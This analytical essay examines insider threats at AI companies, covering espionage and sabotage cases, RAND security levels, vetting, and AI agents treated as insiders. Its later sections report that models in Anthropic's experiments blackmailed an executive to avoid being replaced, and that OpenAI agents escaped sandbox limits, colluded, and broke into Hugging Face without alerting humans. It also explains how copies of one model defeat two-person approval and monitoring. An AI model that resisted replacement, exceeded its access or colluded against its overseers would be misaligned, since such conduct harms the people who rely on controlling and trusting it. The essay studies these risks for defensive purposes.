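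The case also raises the question of who counts towards N. Only executives and their assistants could book the room, so a list of the people entitled to hear those meetings would have been short and would not have included Alfozan. Many more people could have hidden a recorder there, because anyone who could get through the door unobserved could have done it. Prosecutors say Alfozan also asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with Saudi officials. An assistant that can search a company's messages may let any employee learn things that compartmentalisation should keep from them.

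### The argument over Alfozan's motives

Prosecutors have not settled on a motive. In October they told the court that Alfozan might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that they cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They later said he had also been in touch with the Saudi communications minister.

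These contacts are not evidence that Alfozan passed anything on. He had said on a podcast that he hoped to return to Saudi Arabia eventually, and an engineer with that plan might well build relationships with officials there. Senior American officials nevertheless presented his arrest as a matter of national security, which went further than the charge.

Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said that his client had booked the flight in advance. He added that prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with acting as a foreign agent. The defence has since described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. His wife and baby left the United States the day after his arrest, and prosecutors stressed that a Saudi military official had arranged their tickets. The defence replied that the official was her brother-in-law and that she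 left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November and has not been convicted. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier refused him bail, ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse said the case, as it then stood, was not about spying, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

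The week before that hearing, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But at the hearing, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Both statements could be true, because an engineer may have such material for ordinary work. A trial would have to establish what the material was, how it got there and whether anyone else received it.

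### Sabotage at ByteDance

The main known accusation of sabotage at an AI company was made by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, it said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The intern disrupted a research team's project but did not affect ByteDance's commercial products, according to the company. It said online claims that the disruption had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

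Both the accusation and the damage estimate come from ByteDance, which had reason to make the damage look small to its customers and large to the court. If the accusation is true, a temporary, very junior worker had enough access to waste a research team's time and computing power. Such access is hard to avoid because interns need to run experiments on the same machines as everyone else to do useful research.

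The alleged sabotage was also fairly visible. When training keeps failing, engineers look for the cause, though they may blame ordinary software faults for some time. A saboteur who let the training finish but changed what the model learned would give them much less reason to look. The ByteDance case therefore can't show how often someone has falsified a safety test or hidden a flaw in a finished model.

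### Engineers who change employers

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who was leaving for OpenAI, and accused him of taking confidential files. OpenAI and Apple have also been in litigation over claims that departing employees took files to their new jobs. xAI's accusation is plausible because copying files on the way to a competitor would fit the pattern that CERT found in its theft cases, but it comes from a rival of the company Li was joining.

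Suits like this are weak evidence about how common theft is, because employers can gain from them even when they lose. A suit may delay a competitor's new engineer or discourage other staff from leaving. Musk has further reasons to oppose OpenAI, which he helped found and has sued separately. Even an engineer who takes no files knows much about the old employer's methods, and some of this will inevitably influence the work at the new one, so a company can lose algorithmic secrets without anyone betraying it.

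### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors in the 2026 filing for its share sale that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and that it expected more to try. Constantin quotes the warning in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). It describes attempts that had already happened, whereas many of the dangers companies list in such filings, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, are unlikely. The quoted sentence does not specify how many attempts there were, who was behind them or whether any of these people were hired.

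The yearly formula does not fit such applicants, because they are disloyal from their first day. The risk depends on how many people a company hires, and the leading AI companies have quickly added thousands. If one in 10,000 new employees were an impostor whom vetting had missed, a company that hired 2,000 people in a year would have an 18 per cent chance of hiring at least one. A company with a constant headcount would face the same risk if it replaced 2,000 departing employees in a year.

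Anthropic also warned that states and competitors could pressure people after they joined. The clearest precedent is at Twitter, which was not an AI company. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and he received a 42-month sentence. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom for hundreds of thousands of dollars. They accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of similar work, but he left the United States before they could charge him.

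### Strangers outside the office

Employees may also expose secrets without betraying anyone. A federal grand jury has indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian, on charges that include acting as a foreign agent and stalking employees of a technology and defence company. Prosecutors did not name the company, but an unnamed source told Reuters it was Palantir, which makes data-analysis software and has supported Ukraine (*US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*, The Straits Times, November 2026).

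According to prosecutors, D'iu photographed employees' computer screens in a coffee shop and followed one woman for nearly 50 kilometres, until she contacted the police. FBI agents later found ten handwritten addresses, at least five linked to employees' homes. D'iu's alleged partners had told him to set up his computer near the company's offices so they could try to obtain information from people nearby. These claims have not been tested in court, and a person familiar with the company's thinking said the attempted breach failed.

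No employee is accused of helping D'iu, so this is not an insider case. It still shows a risk of having many helpers, because each additional employee is another person whom an outsider can follow home or overhear. Most employees may know nothing worth stealing, but the outsider can keep trying until he finds one who does.

### Why theft of documents dominates

The accusations against Ding, Alfozan and Li concern information, and only the ByteDance intern is accused of sabotage. This may be partly because people will buy information, while usually nobody would pay for damage to a training run. Theft is also easier to recognise afterwards, because prosecutors can match a document found in somebody's account to the original, whereas successful sabotage may look like an ordinary mistake.

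The discoveries in both criminal cases depended on Google learning about a conference and OpenAI checking a room, not on a record of copied files. An insider who had kept away from investors, or had collected information without hidden equipment, might have gone undetected for longer. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." His firm benefits from worry about insiders, and he gave no basis for the number, though assuming that there are no others would be just as arbitrary.

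The cases involve only four people accused over the five years from 2022 to 2026, too few to give a useful rate. If 5,000 people had access to something worth stealing or damaging, the rate is one accusation per 6,250 people per year. If everyone who could reportedly open Ding's documents counts, it is at most one per 200,000 people per year. Some of the accusations may be false, and nobody knows how many insiders went unnoticed.

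None of these cases involves a proven theft of model weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, and the cases that became public over the next eleven months do not change that. However, people outside the companies that developed the models have leaked weights. In early 2023 Meta shared its Llama model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the files online. A year later the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. In both cases the developer had already given copies to others, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well companies protect weights they don't share.

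Insiders may have taken documents rather than weights because far more people can open documents. Weights may also be less useful to a commercial thief, who would have to explain to investors and customers where a very capable model came from. Ding could believably present himself as an expert in building supercomputers because he had worked on Google's. A government that wanted a stolen model for its own use would not need to explain it to anyone. The company might not notice the theft, since its own copy would be unchanged, and if it did notice, it might not tell the public.

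## Security rules for AI companies, their use and their cost

A company can make theft and sabotage harder even if it can't tell which employees might attempt them. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry, and used their advice to define five security levels for protecting model weights. Each level describes the attackers a company should usually be able to stop, and includes the rules of every level below it.

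| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main rules about staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees can open sensitive files, and the system records who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | The weights stay on servers, and the system records every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders | Caps on access, approval by two people, monitoring, and screening every six months |
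| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Even two people together can't reach the machines without further approval, and a reliability programme covers everyone with direct access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works alone with the system, and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection |

SL2 leaves out insiders altogether, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A company can therefore encrypt its files, use strong passwords and guard its data centres, yet have little protection against an engineer whose job includes access to the weights.

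### Fewer people and less data

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and its most important rule limits how many people can reach the weights. RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own programs on the weights, through a connection that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 should work with the weights directly, on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device. At most 20 should be allowed to make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy.

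At the yearly rate of 0.1 per cent used earlier, the chance of at least one insider is 9.5 per cent among 100 people and 2 per cent among 20, compared with 39 per cent among 500. These caps weaken the premise that many people need dangerous access to do their jobs. Most of the company's engineers would still use the model, but through software that returns its answers without giving them the file.

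The limit on data weakens a different premise, that a single betrayal can do very large harm. RAND's example is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. A frontier model may fill a terabyte or more, so one person would need over 80 years to remove it. But fifty researchers with this quota could together remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model, while RAND's suggested ceiling for the whole system is below 1 per cent a year. A company should probably set the ceiling first, because it limits the total loss even if several insiders cooperate.

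### Approval, monitoring and vetting

Under SL3, at least two people must approve any change to security-sensitive code. This also limits the harm one person can do and gives some protection against sabotage as well as theft. As the calculations above showed, the rule is much weaker if an insider can recruit a colleague. SL4 partly addresses this by requiring further approval before even two employees together can physically reach the machines. It also delays changes to the code that controls access to the weights, for example by 24 hours, so that more people can examine each change.

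That delay is one of the few measures that help when managers can't judge the work themselves, because it gives several colleagues who do understand a change time to object. But the levels deal only with keeping the weights secret, so a company could follow every rule at SL3 and still have no reliable way to discover that an engineer had falsified a safety test.

Vetting at SL3 consists of background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Repeated screening is reasonable because many spies turn after their employer has approved them. RAND also wants employees to report worrying behaviour, and cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed such behaviour in almost 40 per cent of cases. The comparable figure for saboteurs, mentioned earlier, was 97 per cent.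 If the difference is real, colleagues may be much better at spotting an angry saboteur than a thief.

Other rules are meant to make betrayal less likely. The company tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights and will prosecute anyone who tampers with them. Such warnings would matter less to someone who already planned to leave, as Linwei Ding did. At SL5 the company also protects people who handle sensitive material, so that criminals or a foreign state can't easily threaten them.

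### How much the experts agreed

RAND asked its experts how likely various attackers would be to succeed against an ordinary target. They gave a well-funded criminal group a 60 to 80 per cent chance of bribing or extorting an insider, but at most a 20 per cent chance of placing a job candidate. They put the chance of placing a candidate at 40 to 60 per cent for a standard operation by a leading state, and at more than 80 per cent for a state's top-priority operation.

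These ratings are far higher than you would expect from a yearly p of 0.1 per cent, because a recruiter can study many employees, approach the most promising one and try again after a refusal. But the ratings are rounded averages of opinion, most of the experts rated fewer than half of the methods, and only two of the 32 experts specialised in insider threats.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights be cut to the low tens, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary or impractical. RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 are therefore best treated as informed guesses, useful mainly as definite figures for a company to compare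 itself with.

### Rules for secrets that people remember

A limit on data does not protect an algorithmic secret that an employee can explain in a few sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore defined five separate security levels for such secrets. A company may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its algorithmic secrets if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

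At the second of these levels, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the company protects whistleblowers. The third adds formal compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement, and software that looks for unusual behaviour. At the fourth, employees must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays. A holiday can expose a saboteur whose scheme needs daily attention, because somebody else must do the work in the meantime. Compulsory holidays are another of the few measures that might reveal wrongdoing to managers who don't understand the work.

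The fifth level resembles wartime Los Alamos. Staff would need a government clearance or an equivalent check, could work only at approved sites, and might live there. Nobody could belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. Los Alamos still employed at least four spies, but its scientists could talk to each other much more freely than this level would allow. The RAND team acknowledges that AI researchers, like the physicists at Los Alamos, often need to combine ideas from several areas.

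### Where the companies stand

OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. These are the right kinds of measures for SL3, but neither statement includes the number of people who can copy a model, so outsiders can't work out either company's security level from them.

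*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies. These are estimates of what is possible, and they don't show which level any company has reached. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could gain customers if companies followed the advice. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias.

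Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a much bolder estimate. He is 90 per cent certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI companies, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. He could be right even if spies are rare. If the companies had 10,000 employees between them for three years, a yearly rate of one spy per 13,000 people would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one spy. That rate is well above the rate of known spies among American clearance holders, but well below the rate at Los Alamos. His estimate is one man's opinion, and it would be correct even if the only spy worked in a sales office and had no access to the weights.

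Anthropic grades its safeguards on its own scale, called AI Safety Levels (ASL). In 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security standard would not cover sophisticated insiders. RAND's SL3, despite its similar name, is meant to stop insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team.

How much this exclusion matters depends on who counts as sophisticated. If the term includes everyone with working access to the weights, the standard doesn't cover the people best placed to steal them. The exclusion may also weaken the defence against outsiders, since RAND notes that measures against insiders also hinder attackers who take over an employee's account. In Anthropic's favour, stopping a skilled and trusted engineer is very hard, and a company that admits the gap is easier to hold to account than one that claims to be secure against everybody. But the standard is voluntary and Anthropic wrote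 it, so the company could narrow the promise without anyone else's agreement.

### Wide access at OpenAI

In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by NDTV, that OpenAI had kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Five people familiar with the company said that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some employees had raised security concerns with senior managers and the board, starting before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Several came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

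OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights or critical details of its models. Both accounts could be true, because an engineer might be unable to copy a model but still able to learn methods that a rival would pay for. OpenAI disputed how valuable the shared code is, but largely didn't address the complaint that too many people could read it.

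Wide access also helps outsiders, because every employee's account becomes worth stealing. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had reduced the risk of similar attacks. In 2023 another outsider took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said this person had reached only message channels open to the whole company. If so, details about its most important model were available to every employee.

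Anthropic has had a similar problem. The start-up Cathedral Systems said in October 2026 that it had broken in and reached channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic account records.

OpenAI seems to be changing. It says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three of the people told Reuters it had not done this before. One person said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security. If that is accurate, it is a large commitment, and it suggests that much work remained.

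### Closed rooms and former intelligence officers

More than a year earlier, in July 2025, the Financial Times had described a much stricter OpenAI. It reported that the company was using "information tenting", under which only employees formally admitted to a project could discuss it, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* reports that OpenAI had also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked its systems from connecting to the internet without approval. Perhaps OpenAI closed off its newest models but kept older habits elsewhere, which would explain why insiders gave the two news organisations such different impressions.

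In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and keeps public and private meeting rooms in different areas. According to Constantin's summary of the article, Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Such barriers reduce the number of people who could plant a recorder in a meeting room, as prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of doing at OpenAI.

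The companies have also recruited people who used to catch spies or work with them. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. These people may recognise a foreign recruiter's methods sooner than an engineer would. But they are insiders too, and they know unusually well how the company looks for insider threats, so it needs to check their work as well.

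Everyone else gets training. OpenAI has told employees about a spy who brought a child to a San Francisco playground and befriended an employee who was there as a parent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The company also tells them to wipe whiteboards after meetings and avoid wearing clothes with its logo. This should reduce careless leaks and may help honest employees recognise attempts to recruit them, but it would have no effect on an employee who had joined the company to spy.

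### Clearances for AI researchers

Ordinary companies usually check only an applicant's criminal record and past jobs. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt something closer to an American security clearance for people who handle model weights, secret methods or other sensitive research. Investigators would look at an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and social media, and possibly at patterns of mental health treatment. The process could include a polygraph, despite its poor record in screening.

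The government could give these researchers formal clearances, or investigators could use only the most useful parts of the clearance process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence. Formal clearances would let officials share classified warnings with the company. But they would also give the government influence over whom a private company employs, so rejected researchers would need a fair way to appeal.

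Deeper checks would probably help most against applicants with false identities, because they already have something to hide. If these checks caught half of the impostors that ordinary vetting missed, the chance of hiring one in the earlier example would fall from 18 to about 10 per cent. Deeper checks help less against employees who become disloyal after they are hired, as most of the American spies counted earlier did, so Gekker and colleagues also want regular checks on existing staff.

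The experts who helped set the agenda's priorities ranked these checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but left them out of the ten most important areas. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that overly strict rules could slow research, make a company dependent on a few approved people and drive away talented applicants.

### Screening foreign nationals

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the American firm Gladstone AI, calls for stricter screening of foreign nationals. Officials in the Trump administration have also described Chinese employees at AI companies as a security weakness, and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. The concern has some basis, because a government can more easily threaten someone whose parents live under its control. Coercion was rare among the American spies counted earlier, but few of them may have had close family in the countries they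 spied for, so their cases are weak evidence about foreign researchers.

Those cases do show that citizenship doesn't guarantee loyalty. Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were also Americans. A rule excluding foreigners would not have kept out any of these Americans.

If the companies excluded foreigners, they would also lose many of their best people. Mint reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and that China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Ordinary American clearances are open only to citizens, so a company that copied the system exactly would exclude these researchers without investigating them. Some would probably go to work for competitors abroad and take with them what they remembered of the algorithmic secrets the policy was meant to protect.

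Even if foreign nationals were more likely to turn, giving fewer people access would usually be a better remedy than excluding them. Suppose that 500 people have access to the weights, and that 200 of them are foreign nationals. Each foreign national has a 0.5 per cent chance of turning in a given year, and each citizen has a 0.1 per cent chance. The chance that at least one person turns that year is then 73 per cent. Replacing all 200 foreign nationals with citizens would lower it to 39 per cent. Limiting access to twelve people would lower it to about 6 per cent, even if all twelve were foreign nationals.

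The same example illustrates the fairness objection. On average, one of the 200 would turn in a given year, and the company would have removed the other 199 for something they were never going to do. City AM notes that a large share of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent and that concern about xenophobia in the industry is growing. Suspicion of a whole group may also create the grievances that recruiters look for and make threatened employees less willing to report the threat. It would be fairer, and probably more useful, to check everyone with sensitive access for pressures such as debts or threatened relatives, and to help those who come forward.

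### What tight security costs

Most writers on AI security accept that strict rules slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the slowdown to become noticeable at their third security level, and think the fourth and fifth would fundamentally change how a company works. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote of the industry's leaders that "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure".

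Security rules probably slow research. A researcher who can't read another team's results may repeat its failed experiments, and one who must wait for two approvals will try fewer ideas. City AM reported that information tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed their collaboration. But that report is second-hand, and the RAND studies also rely on expert judgement about the slowdown. Nobody quoted in these sources can say whether SL3 would slow a company's work by 2 per cent or 30 per cent. The historical evidence is little better, since Leo Szilard's estimate for the atomic bomb was only an opinion.

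Companies could measure some of this themselves. A company could introduce new restrictions in half of its teams a few months before the rest, then compare how long ordinary experiments took in each group during those months. The comparison would not capture ideas that never arose because the right two people never met, and losing those ideas may be the restrictions' most harmful effect.

Safety research could suffer more than other work. Interpretability, a branch of safety research that tries to understand models by examining what happens inside them, often requires direct use of the weights. RAND notes that popular software for this research gives the user full access to the weights and so would break the rules at SL3. Researchers would have to work through limited connections or in an isolated room. At SL4 nobody from outside the company could have access to the weights, so independent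 researchers could not study them directly. If the rest of the company continued at its usual speed, it might finish a model before its safety researchers understood it.

Better tools could reduce this burden. RAND suggests letting researchers send data through a model and get back the output of its final layer without having a copy of the model file. It thinks such restricted connections could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Some interpretability work also needs to examine earlier layers, so the engineers who design these connections would have to know what safety researchers do.

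Slower research may still be worthwhile if it prevents a theft. Suppose that strict rules slow a company by 10 per cent, or about five weeks of progress a year, and that a theft would reduce its lead over its rivals by a year. The rules then save more of its lead than they lose only if they lower the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose also that every insider with access who tries to steal the weights succeeds. If p is 0.1 per cent, reducing access from 500 people to 20 lowers the chance of theft from 39 to 2 per cent, which easily justifies the delay. If p is 0.01 per cent, the chance falls only from 4.9 to 0.2 per cent, and the rules lose more of the company's lead than they save. This comparison leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which might justify the rules even then.

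## AI systems doing the helpers' work

RAND's caps on access limit the number of people who have it, but AI agents now do some of the work that AI companies used to hire people for. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as code and the internet. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so the figure depends partly on the judgement of the systems it describes.

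Other measures also show fast but incomplete replacement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions, and it matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Claude wrote a large majority of Anthropic's new code, but Anthropic did not think AI had made its research twice as fast. The agents probably still add to the research staff more than they replace it.

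If agents replaced employees, fewer people would need access and the risk from people would fall, an advantage of the kind Bostrom expected. But the agents would need much of the access that the employees had. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that models used inside a company often have access to its code, training systems and safety tests, and sometimes to the weights. Models may get this access before anyone outside the company has tested them. Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

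### Whether a model can be an insider

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) that governments should treat these models as insiders. The paper starts from the official American definition, under which an insider has authorised access and uses it, "wittingly or unwittingly", in a way that harms national security. This definition does not require malice or a mind. AI models already have such access, since the US military runs them on classified networks and more than 1.3 million people have used its AI platform. In tests, models have sabotaged tasks, leaked information and tried to copy their own weights. But most American rules on insiders refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes that monitor employees may not cover AI models.

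European rules have partly closed this gap. Delaney and colleagues note that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to guard against insider threats, including sabotage by models.

The official definition is broader than the one used so far here, because it includes people who do harm by mistake. Under the narrower definition, an agent that deletes a database because it misread an instruction is not an insider, and neither is an engineer who carelessly reveals a secret in conversation. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a model which misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so in ordinary use. This warning is hard to reconcile with their claim that the risks from models and from people are "functionally indistinguishable".

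In their RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer make the more modest claim that the basic principles of personnel security also apply to AI. They divide its measures into those an organisation takes before it trusts someone, such as vetting, those it takes afterwards, such as monitoring, and the management that supports both. A company can likewise test a model before giving it access, watch what it does and put somebody in charge of the risk. They also think warning signs will be harder to recognise in AI than in people, partly because a model can learn more about avoiding detection. Unlike people, most AI systems can do little in the physical world for now. An AI agent could not have hidden a recorder behind a television, as prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of doing at OpenAI.

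### Thirty thousand copies of one employee

The headcount formula assumes that people become disloyal independently of one another, but copies of one model have the same weights and therefore largely the same dispositions. If a company ran 30,000 agents at once and each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of being disloyal, about 30 would be. The number would nearly always be between 15 and 45, so the company could plan for it, as shops plan for theft.

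Now suppose instead that there is a chance q, also 0.1 per cent, that training has left a flaw that every copy of the model shares. The average number of disloyal agents is still 30, but the actual number is zero in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 30,000 in the remaining case. The chance of a shared flaw doesn't depend on how many agents the company runs, but it grows with the number of different models. If q is 1 per cent and the company introduces four new models a year, each trained separately, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 4 per cent.

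A shared flaw also defeats the two-person rule. With independent agents, the chance that both members of a pair are disloyal is one in a million. With copies of one model it is one in 1,000, the same as for a single agent, so the second signature adds no protection. Across 15,000 pairs, the chance of at least one disloyal pair is higher with independent agents, at 1.5 per cent, than with copies, at 0.1 per cent. But that failure would involve one pair, and other agents could still catch it. A shared flaw would affect every pair, as well as any copies that the company used as monitors.

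Real copies fall between these extremes, because each works on a different task and sees different information. A flaw might appear only when an agent is stuck, or when it reads a particular message. A model from another company would be a more independent check, but companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models may share some flaws.

Copies of an AI model share the same dispositions, which has one clear benefit. A company that finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, and can withdraw the model everywhere on the same day. By contrast, an employer who catches one human spy learns little about the other employees.

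### No past to check and no known limit

Background checks work because people have a past they did not arrange for their employer's benefit. A new model has no earlier employers or neighbours to question, and investigators can't tell from its training data what it will do with access to the weights.

The company can test an AI model far more often than anyone could test a person. If the model behaves well in 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 30,000 agents doing one task each, that rate would mean about 90 failures. To lower that upper limit to about one failure, the company would need 100,000 clean tests, which is feasible for software.

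The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the work. A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, as a spy does during a polygraph. The tests must also cover the situations that matter, which the company may not have imagined.

Companies are also unsure what their models can do. METR, a non-profit research group, measures this by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result for Mythos Preview, which was "at least" 16 hours. METR could not give a more exact figure because the model was at the upper end of what its tasks could measure, so a security officer could not tell from this result how much more the model could do.

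The fifth premise of the original argument, that those in charge can't judge what a helper is able to do, is harder to reject when the helpers are AI systems. A manager can compare an engineer with others they have met, and an engineer's skills change slowly. According to The Next Web, the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continued for a year, AI would go from completing 16-hour tasks to completing 128-hour tasks, which is more than three working weeks. A restriction that held last year's model might not hold this year's, and the company might discover this only when the model got past it.

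### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known experiments on models as insiders are in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025. The researchers had each model handle email at an invented company, where it could read all the company's messages and send its own. In the main version, they told the model to promote American interests. The emails showed that the company was changing direction and that an executive called Kyle meant to replace the model that afternoon. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair.

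Most of the 16 models often threatened him, though nobody told them to. The table gives results for some of them, based on 100 attempts each.

| Model | Attempts that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

A small addition to the instructions raised the figure for Llama 4 Maverick to 12 per cent. In another scenario, a competitor asked the model for secret defence blueprints, and at least some models from every developer leaked information or did something else harmful. Direct orders not to do such things often failed.

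The researchers acknowledge that they built a trap. They wrote the emails to suggest that honest persuasion had failed, that the board was out of reach and that Kyle's likely successors shared his views, which left harm as the only apparent way for the model to reach its goal. A person reading the emails might also have found the evidence of the affair suspiciously convenient. Because the conditions were chosen to produce blackmail, the 96 per cent figure is not a base rate and should not be used in the headcount formula. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time, and companies have since replaced these models with newer ones.

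Comparisons within the experiments are still useful. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the misbehaviour disappeared, and either one alone was enough to bring it back. So the models' behaviour depended on the situation rather than on general hostility, much as a demotion may affect how a human employee behaves. The results also count against using a second company's model as an independent check, since rival developers' models failed in the same way. But the large difference between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 suggests that choosing the second model carefully could help.

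In a further test, the researchers asked Claude to decide first whether the situation was real. Claude misbehaved more often when it said the situation was real. A company that relied on tests to approve a model would hope for the opposite.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real case occurred a year later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without general internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data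 was not affected.

Three researchers from outside AI safety groups, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. OpenAI did not pay the researchers, but it could remove confidential details from what they published. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

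Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. In the earlier calculation, each human colleague had a 10 per cent chance of joining an insider. If each agent had a 90 per cent chance of joining, a rule requiring a second agent's approval would stop only one attempt in ten, and requiring ten separate approvals would still let 35 per cent through. In the earlier calculation, a colleague might also report the approach. Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

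These agents were not a random sample. Most of those that went looking for help had impossible tasks, and the 700 attackers were only a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI had started. Many others might have refused, or might have joined if they had found the board. But the evidence shows that once copies of a model faced the same difficulty and could talk to each other, nearly all acted the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so using a different model from the same company was not much of a safeguard.

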